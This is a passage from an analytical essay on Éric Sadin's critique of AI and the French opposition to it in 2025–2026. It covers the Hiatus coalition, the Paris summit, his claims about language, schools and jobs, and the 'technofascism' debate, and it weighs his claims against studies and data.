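Others besides Sadin organised opposition that week. On 6 February, Hiatus, a coalition of more than twenty organisations, published an op-ed in Le Monde, *L'intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025). Its members included the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and the long-established human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme. According to Hiatus' *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (2025), the coalition launched the next day with a manifesto and plans for joint action over the following months.

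Hiatus and Sadin both refused to treat the spread of AI as inevitable, attacked public subsidies and distrusted European regulation. Hiatus described the EU's AI Act as a law that promotes a growing market while claiming to control it. Both campaigns also involved people from the Solidaires union federation, whose postal and IT unions spoke at the theatre and whose co-secretary, Julie Le Mazier, signed the tribune.

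Their reasons differed more. In his announcement, Sadin asks what role remains for human beings on Earth, and lists a diagram of AI's environmental impact as one item in the programme. The tribune begins with the capital, data, minerals, water and energy that AI requires, then covers the exploitation of workers in poorer countries and discrimination by gender, class and race. It mentions "anthropological" consequences, which are central to Sadin's case, only as a risk of delegating health or education to machines. According to the tribune, it is too early to judge those consequences. It calls for democratic control of the technology and a drastic limit on its uses.

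Hiatus's case is easier to test than Sadin's. Researchers can measure a data centre's water use or compare error rates between groups of benefit claimants, but it is unclear what observation would show that AI had redefined humanity. The tribune also explains how harm falls differently on different social classes, which Ouellet found missing from Sadin's 2021 book. Sadin's appeal has other strengths. Translators who would never read a report on the mining of raw materials immediately recognise the loss of a skill, and his assembly gave them a chance to speak.

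The network engineer Bortzmeyer (2025) generally agrees with the organisations behind Hiatus, but argues in *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?* that their appeal is misdirected because it gives AI too large a role. The objection applies at least as strongly to Sadin. A government that wants fewer staff in its job centres can cut them with or without a chatbot, and banning the chatbot would not bring them back. Hiatus partly anticipates this objection by writing that AI works in symbiosis with austerity. Sadin's announcement presents AI itself as the point where two visions of the world collide, which makes it harder to see when a dispute is really about budgets.

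### What the government took up

The official summit focused mainly on investment and did not come close to meeting Sadin's demand for a different direction. Pillaudin reports that Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI, mostly from foreign funds, and that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke of mobilising 200 billion. Sixty-one countries approved the final declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

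On creators' rights, the government moved towards a market for training data, although Sadin had warned creators against any such market, however ethical. Szczepanski (2025) reported in *Culture at the IA summit*, a week before the summit, that the organisers had dropped a planned charter on copyright and that a presidential adviser considered the subject too Franco-French. Four days later, the culture minister, Rachida Dati, insisted that it was not, and promised national consultations on an "ethical market" that respects copyright. In a speech opening later talks under Marc Bourreau and Maxime Boutron, the Ministère de la Culture regretted the "sterile" opposition between AI and culture. The ministry's first concrete cultural announcement at the Grand Palais was a fund to protect threatened heritage sites, with most of the money promised by Microsoft.

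Workers had some voice at the official event. The CGT (2025) sent a contribution but strongly regretted that the organisers had not formally approached it, the other French unions or their European and international counterparts. In remarks at the summit, published in Scoop's *AI Action Summit*, Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation argued for protecting and involving workers. He called a future of work shaped by AI inevitable, though its outcomes were still open, and so conceded the point that Sadin and Hiatus disputed. Three days before the summit, the CESE, the state's advisory council for economic and social affairs, hosted a morning of discussion on citizens' part in developing AI (*IA : la voie citoyenne*, 2025). These were all chances to comment on a policy already under way, whereas Sadin had asked for the power to set conditions.

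The environment fared a little better. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp said that the debate on making AI sustainable had reached international politics and would stay there. Sustainability was one of the seven themes at the theatre, but it was also a priority of Hiatus and many other groups, so Sadin can claim little of the credit. On work, the unions were still waiting when the labour ministry held a conference for the summit's anniversary. There, Force Ouvrière, one of the large union confederations, called for concrete action for workers and asked in the headline of its press release, *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France*, whether deeds would follow at last.

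## Language, work and schools, 2025 and 2026

Eight months after the counter-summit, Sadin returned to the French press with *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* ("the desert of ourselves"), which L'échappée published on 3 October 2025. Two weeks later the publisher added a cheap paperback of his opinion pieces and interviews since 2013. L'échappée's *Penser à temps* (2025), a notice for booksellers, predicted that the two titles together would be an event and that all the media would cover them. L'échappée's *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), an early notice for the main book, said each of his books with the publisher had sold more than 15,000 copies. The final version claimed that figure for only three.

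Libération (2025) published a two-page interview with Sadin in its weekend edition of 18 and 19 October. One of the two interviewers, Jean-Christophe Féraud, had also interviewed him in 2016. Sadin covered most of the book's themes in the 2025 interview and returned to them in 2026 with Spanish and Argentine newspapers, after the Spanish translation appeared.

### What changed after 2018

Sébastien Navarro reviewed the book in January 2026 in *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, published by À contretemps, a French site with anarchist sympathies. He recalls that in 2018 Sadin denied that AI was an "anthropological break" and saw the end of politics as the danger. Seven years later, Sadin wrote that a redefinition of the human being was already under way.

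Sadin changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT, and said in an interview for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* that he slept very badly that night (Fontevecchia, 2026, *Éric Sadin*). He calls the change in AI its "intellectual and creative turn", because machines now take on tasks that used to require people's intellectual and creative faculties. For example, a chatbot writes a recruiter's letter, whereas the recruitment software he criticised in 2018 picked whom the recruiter should hire.

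Sadin (2026) opens *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, the Spanish translation of his book, with a fable. Nightingales learn to sing by listening to their elders, practising and competing, until some of them invent automata that compose the songs. The other birds don't protest, and most rush to the machines, pleased to have time for other things, though nobody ever finds out what those things are. Sadin then explains the birds' behaviour through two centuries of human history, in which utilitarianism taught people to judge everything by its benefits, and industrial work took away the use of their abilities and gave them comfort in return.

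This history is hard to reconcile with the claim of a sudden break. If people have been giving up their faculties since the steam engine, November 2022 looks like one more step. Sadin told Fontevecchia that earlier tools mostly extended the body, by lifting heavier loads or moving people faster, whereas generative AI takes over the faculties that are most distinctively human. But he also conceded that industrial machines had turned workers into something like robots, which means that some workers, such as weavers in 1820, had already gone through such a break.

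Sadin insists that the skill of the nightingale in the fable is not innate, yet a few pages later he writes of machines that sideline our "innate gifts". The fable gives the better account of skill. Sutherland had objected that people acquire judgement through practice and with the help of tools, and a skill that needs practice is the kind that a machine could cause people to lose.

The Spanish blogger Ramón Besonías (2026) complains in *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round* that this history leaves out benefits such as medicine, food and easier work. He suggests that without them, a Sadin born into a working-class family might be spending twelve hours a day down a mine. He also thinks Sadin reduces people to passive victims. The first complaint is a fair criticism of the book's introduction, although Sadin did mention benefits when he spoke to Fontevecchia. The second is harder to accept, because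 the point of the story is the nightingales' eagerness.

### Does a chatbot pick the most frequent next word?

Sadin told *Libération* that, after a given word, the AI selects whichever word has most often followed it in past usage, so it tends to restate what has already been said. He argued that people work by association, each connecting thoughts differently, and that nobody knows what they will say a moment from now. He finds the freedom of human speech in this uncertainty. He calls the machine's output *thanatologos*, from the Greek words for death and speech, meaning a lifeless, standardised, mathematical pseudo-language.

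He is describing a much simpler machine than ChatGPT. A program that only counted which word most often follows "the" would give the same answer in a recipe and in a court judgment. A language model uses the whole passage so far, often thousands of words, to assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. In the first stage of training, developers run it on enormous quantities of text and adjust billions of internal numbers so that the piece that came next gets a higher probability. Most of the passages it processes later have never been written before, so it has to extend patterns to new cases rather than look up past frequencies.

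The software usually picks a word at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Suppose "sea" has a probability of 40% and "harbour" 10%, a ratio of four to one. A temperature of T raises that ratio to the power 1/T, so the ratio falls to two to one at a temperature of 2 and rises to sixteen to one at 0.5. The software is certain to pick the most likely word only at a temperature of zero.

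Later training weakens Sadin's argument more. Developers have the model attempt problems, have people or programs score the attempts, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how many people have written it before, so a model that learns from such scores is no longer just imitating past usage.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. (The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows as the tables get bigger.) Many researchers had expected 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), so a machine that could only repeat what people most often say would have given 2 as the answer.

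Sadin said only that the machine "tends" to repeat, and he could reply that proofs can be checked in a way that love letters can't. His fear of uniformity has some support in ordinary prose. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, gave some writers of very short stories access to ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative on average, but the stories also resembled one another more. That is a loss to literature as a whole that no single author would notice, though it falls well short of a dead language.

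The human half of the contrast is weaker than it sounds, because people are fairly predictable when they write. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts. They guessed well enough that he estimated each letter carries about one bit of new information, compared with more than four if every letter were equally likely. Unpredictability is also different from freedom, since the roll of a die is unpredictable but not free.

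In his 2026 book on technocritique, Regnauld considers the criticism that these systems don't work already obsolete. Sadin's claim about frequent words comes close to this. Dropping it would weaken Sadin's case little, because his main objection applies even to a machine that writes superbly.

### Writing for oneself, and schools

That objection concerns the person who stops writing. Sadin ranks the ability to express oneself in one's own name first among the faculties that people are handing over. If a man asks a chatbot for a speech for his father's funeral, the speech may be better than anything he could have written, but he won't have had to work out what he thought of his father.

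The worry is old. In *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle*, the French philosopher Alombert (2026) goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates asks what writing, then a new technique, does to memory. Alombert takes from Bernard Stiegler the idea that philosophy began with such questions. Labourdette, in *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences*, groups Alombert and Sadin together as critics of AI's effects, and says Alombert thinks language models wear away people's cognitive capacities. Writing did change what people remembered, but it also became the practice that Sadin now wants to protect. Whether a technique weakens people depends partly on what they learn to do with it, and most of them learn this at school.

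Sadin told *Libération* that schools were already in chaos, with teachers who no longer understood their mission and crowds of pupils who had given up writing, but he offered no figures. In Spain he went further, warning that children will ask why they should go to school if AI is going to do all the work (Agüero, 2026, *Èric Sadin, filósofo*).

Experiments support part of this. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, followed nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice, but when the researchers took it away, they scored 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A second group used a version that gave hints designed with teachers instead of answers. They improved even more in practice, and the harm in the later test largely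 disappeared.

The evidence on writing is thinner. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 adults, mostly students, to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Most of the ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, while nearly everyone else could. The study was small and can't show whether anyone permanently loses the ability to write, but it fits Sadin's complaint about people who produce text without forming the thoughts in it.

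The Turkish result suggests that schools can prevent much of the damage by controlling how the tool works, a more hopeful conclusion than Sadin's. Official policy often relies on the pupil's attitude instead. Schwerzmann (2025), in *Intelligence artificielle générative*, describes education authorities in Germany and the Swiss canton of Vaud that want generative AI in class as long as pupils take a "critical" stance towards it. A twelve-year-old who has never built an argument is in no position to criticise one, so Sadin's insistence on writing first is good advice here. He also rightly blames adults rather than the children who use generative AI. Fernández Irusta reports that in Buenos Aires he attacked adults who "abandon" their children to it.

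Navarro admires the book but thinks its picture of the past is too flattering. He points out that the old chalk-and-blackboard schools also drilled and punished children, and taught them that inequality was natural. Some teachers of the Third Republic gave pupils rulers to hold as if they were rifles. Writing lessons alone did not make those pupils free thinkers, so Sadin needs to say what kind of school he is defending as well as which machine he wants to keep out of it.

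### Talking machines that sell, and images of unknown origin

Sadin calls the business built on artificial speech "linguistic capitalism". He told Libération that it aims to sell subscriptions to machines that speak in people's place, and to create a close, continuous bond with each user so that the machine can guide that person in everything, including purchases. He noted that chatbots already served as psychological coaches and that some of these relationships had ended in suicide.

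The researcher Frédéric Kaplan used the phrase "linguistic capitalism" before Sadin did, in a 2011 article in *Le Monde diplomatique* about how Google auctions words to advertisers. Kaplan was describing a company that earns money from the words people type, and Sadin adds a machine that chooses its own words to influence those people. The commercial part was already visible when Sadin spoke, because less than three weeks earlier OpenAI had begun letting American users buy from some online sellers inside ChatGPT. That feature does not prove that the chatbot chooses its words to make people buy, and Sadin cited no test showing that it does.

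Sadin also expects that soon nobody will be able to tell where an image came from or what kind of thing it is, a problem he calls "generalised indistinction". He argued that a society needs shared reference points as well as shared principles, and that without them people stop understanding one another and violence grows.

Sadin uses a separate term, "phantasmatic image", for pictures that people can now make instantly from their own wishes or delusions. His example was the AI-generated video of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu relaxing in a Gaza rebuilt as a beach resort. He said such fabrications make any whim seem possible. This can happen even when nobody mistakes them for real footage, so labels that identify AI images would help against indistinction but not against this effect. In the passage Navarro quotes, Sadin says that true and false will both become obsolete and give way to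 an "atmosphere" of fantasy. This is surely too strong, because people who argue about whether a video is fake still care about the difference between true and false.

Sadin has a similar fear about art. He said that if everyone generates novels, films and songs to their own taste, they will lose interest in what a particular other person has made. Spotify was already filling up with AI-generated music, and an AI-generated actress had provoked protests in Hollywood. The protests suggest that many people still want a human being behind the work.

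### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

Sadin accepts that new technology often created jobs as it destroyed others, which the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction, but he says this process is over. He told *Libération* that more than 70% of the world's jobs are in services, and that most of them use the intellectual and creative faculties that AI now imitates. Workers once moved from farms to factories and then to offices, but he sees no "quaternary" sector for them to move to next.

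The figure is wrong for the world. The International Labour Organization estimates that services made up about half of global employment in the early 2020s, and agriculture about a quarter. The services share passes 70% in rich countries such as France. Services also include cleaners, cooks, drivers and care workers, whose jobs require manual work and physical presence. With these corrections, the forecast describes a serious risk to office workers in rich countries rather than to humanity as a whole.

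The missing fourth sector matters less than Sadin thinks, because new occupations can appear inside the old sectors. Construction in the United States is an example. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. So far, the building boom has added more jobs than companies say they have cut because of AI. But many of these jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and a graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

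Sadin had spoken of hundreds of thousands of jobs destroyed, and Goldman's total roughly supports this. It amounts to about 5,000 jobs a month over 42 months, while U.S. employers ordinarily lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). But hiring had stalled, and layoff figures don't capture companies that stop recruiting beginners. Goldman saw AI weighing on graphic design, marketing and customer service, much the kind of work Sadin meant. The "hurricane" he predicted had not arrived by the end of 2026, but the forecast can't be called refuted either, because he gave no date for it and the systems were still improving fast.

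Other French critics expect work to get worse rather than disappear. Jarrige (2025), in *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, reviews a book by the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell, who argues that AI breaks jobs into ever smaller tasks, as factory managers did a century ago. A Mediapart article on the same book uses journalism and translation as examples. People still have to prepare the data for AI and check and correct its output, so the work remains, but the people doing it lose their autonomy. This account matches the testimony of translators at the counter-summit better than Sadin's forecast does, and it gives unions something to bargain over now.

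Navarro tells a similar story about a man who looked after the green spaces in his village and was happily planning the educational panels for a new arboretum. The man kept his job, but his superior told him to drop the panels because AI would do them faster and better.

### Anhumanity and the quarrel over "technofascism"

Sadin uses the word "anhumanity" for a condition in which people intervene less and less in the course of events, because some systems organise the world and others think and create for them. He also expects humanoid robots to take over many everyday tasks. He had already raised this prospect of people left without a role before the counter-summit.

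Sadin called the rival term "technofascism" staggeringly simplistic. Fascism is a century old, he said, and presupposes authoritarian rule and the imposition of a single order. The term had become common among French critics of Silicon Valley. Ten days before the interview, Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet were due to discuss it while presenting their book *Apocalypse Nerds* at a bookshop café in Montreuil, according to OpenAgenda's *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"* (2025).

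Sadin sees a coalition of four interests. Technology companies want profit. Politicians believe that digital innovation is the bright future of capitalism. Businesses and public institutions use the systems to cut costs, and billions of people enjoy the convenience and distraction. He said it is childish to blame only the "big bad wolves" of tech.

The coalition explains why so many people adopted ChatGPT without being forced to, which the word "fascism" can't. Regnauld notes that the French are among the world's most active users of generative AI. But his book opens with a chapter on French "technofascism", and the introduction gives reasons for taking the term seriously. American immigration agents use facial recognition on their phones in the street every day, and French police use similar tools illegally. Some French investors combine support for technology with a reactionary social programme.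 Regnauld does not treat the industry as a single ideological bloc, so Sadin's charge of simplicity does not apply to him.

Sadin's list, by contrast, omits the police and the army, which is strange for a writer who began by writing about surveillance. It also includes a schoolgirl who uses a chatbot for her homework alongside the company that designed it, as though both played a comparable part. The two accounts are compatible, because millions of people can welcome a technology for its convenience while a government uses it to hunt migrants.

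In his introduction, Regnauld criticises technocritics whose unspoken goal is a break with industrial modernity, and others who demand a halt to AI without questioning the capitalism that finances it. He does not name Sadin. Sadin's account of a long history of dispossession is open to the first criticism, but the second hardly fits him, since he has attacked the economics of the digital industry from the start.

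### A window of two or three years

Asked about the counter-summit, Sadin called it an intense, crowded day and a world first, but admitted that the movement had since lost momentum. He therefore ended the book with what he called a practical guide to action, made up of seven demands he considers non-negotiable and seven types of action. He did not tell *Libération* what the demands or types of action were.

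In October 2025, Sadin said people had two or three years to insist on a say in their own affairs, after which automation would have taken hold and it would be permanently too late. That puts the deadline between October 2027 and October 2028. He named no event that would show it had passed.

The urgency fits badly with the book's introduction, where Sadin writes that once people begin to give up some of their attributes, the process is irreversible except at the margins, through the fierce will of a few. Navarro quotes the passage and senses that Sadin no longer really believes in his own demands. Hebrew is a counterexample to Sadin's claim. It had no native speakers for many centuries, but is now the everyday language of millions because families and schools set out to revive it. The possibility of recovering a lost ability with institutional support is a better argument for collective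 action than the claim that the loss is irreversible.

In 2026 Sadin's language grew harsher. He told El País that AI "reeks of death", and *Eric Sadin* (Verdú, 2026) reports his belief that governments should have banned it. In the introduction to the book he had said only that one might dream of a call for a ban, and regretted that nobody made one. He told Fontevecchia that a person cannot be anticapitalist, or refuse to fly, and then use ChatGPT or Claude. The comparison with flying understates his case, because one person who gives up flying makes no noticeable difference to the climate, while one who goes on writing keeps the skill whatever everyone else does. But a freelance translator whose clients expect the speed and prices of machine translation has much less choice about using AI.

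Sadin has begun to look to governments to help writers. According to Diario Jornada's *Éric Sadin advierte que la IA amenaza a los escritores* (2026), he warned that the figure of the author could disappear by the early 2030s and proposed an international agreement to protect literary creation. States would have to negotiate and enforce it, though he had spent the previous decade accusing their leaders of serving the technology industry.
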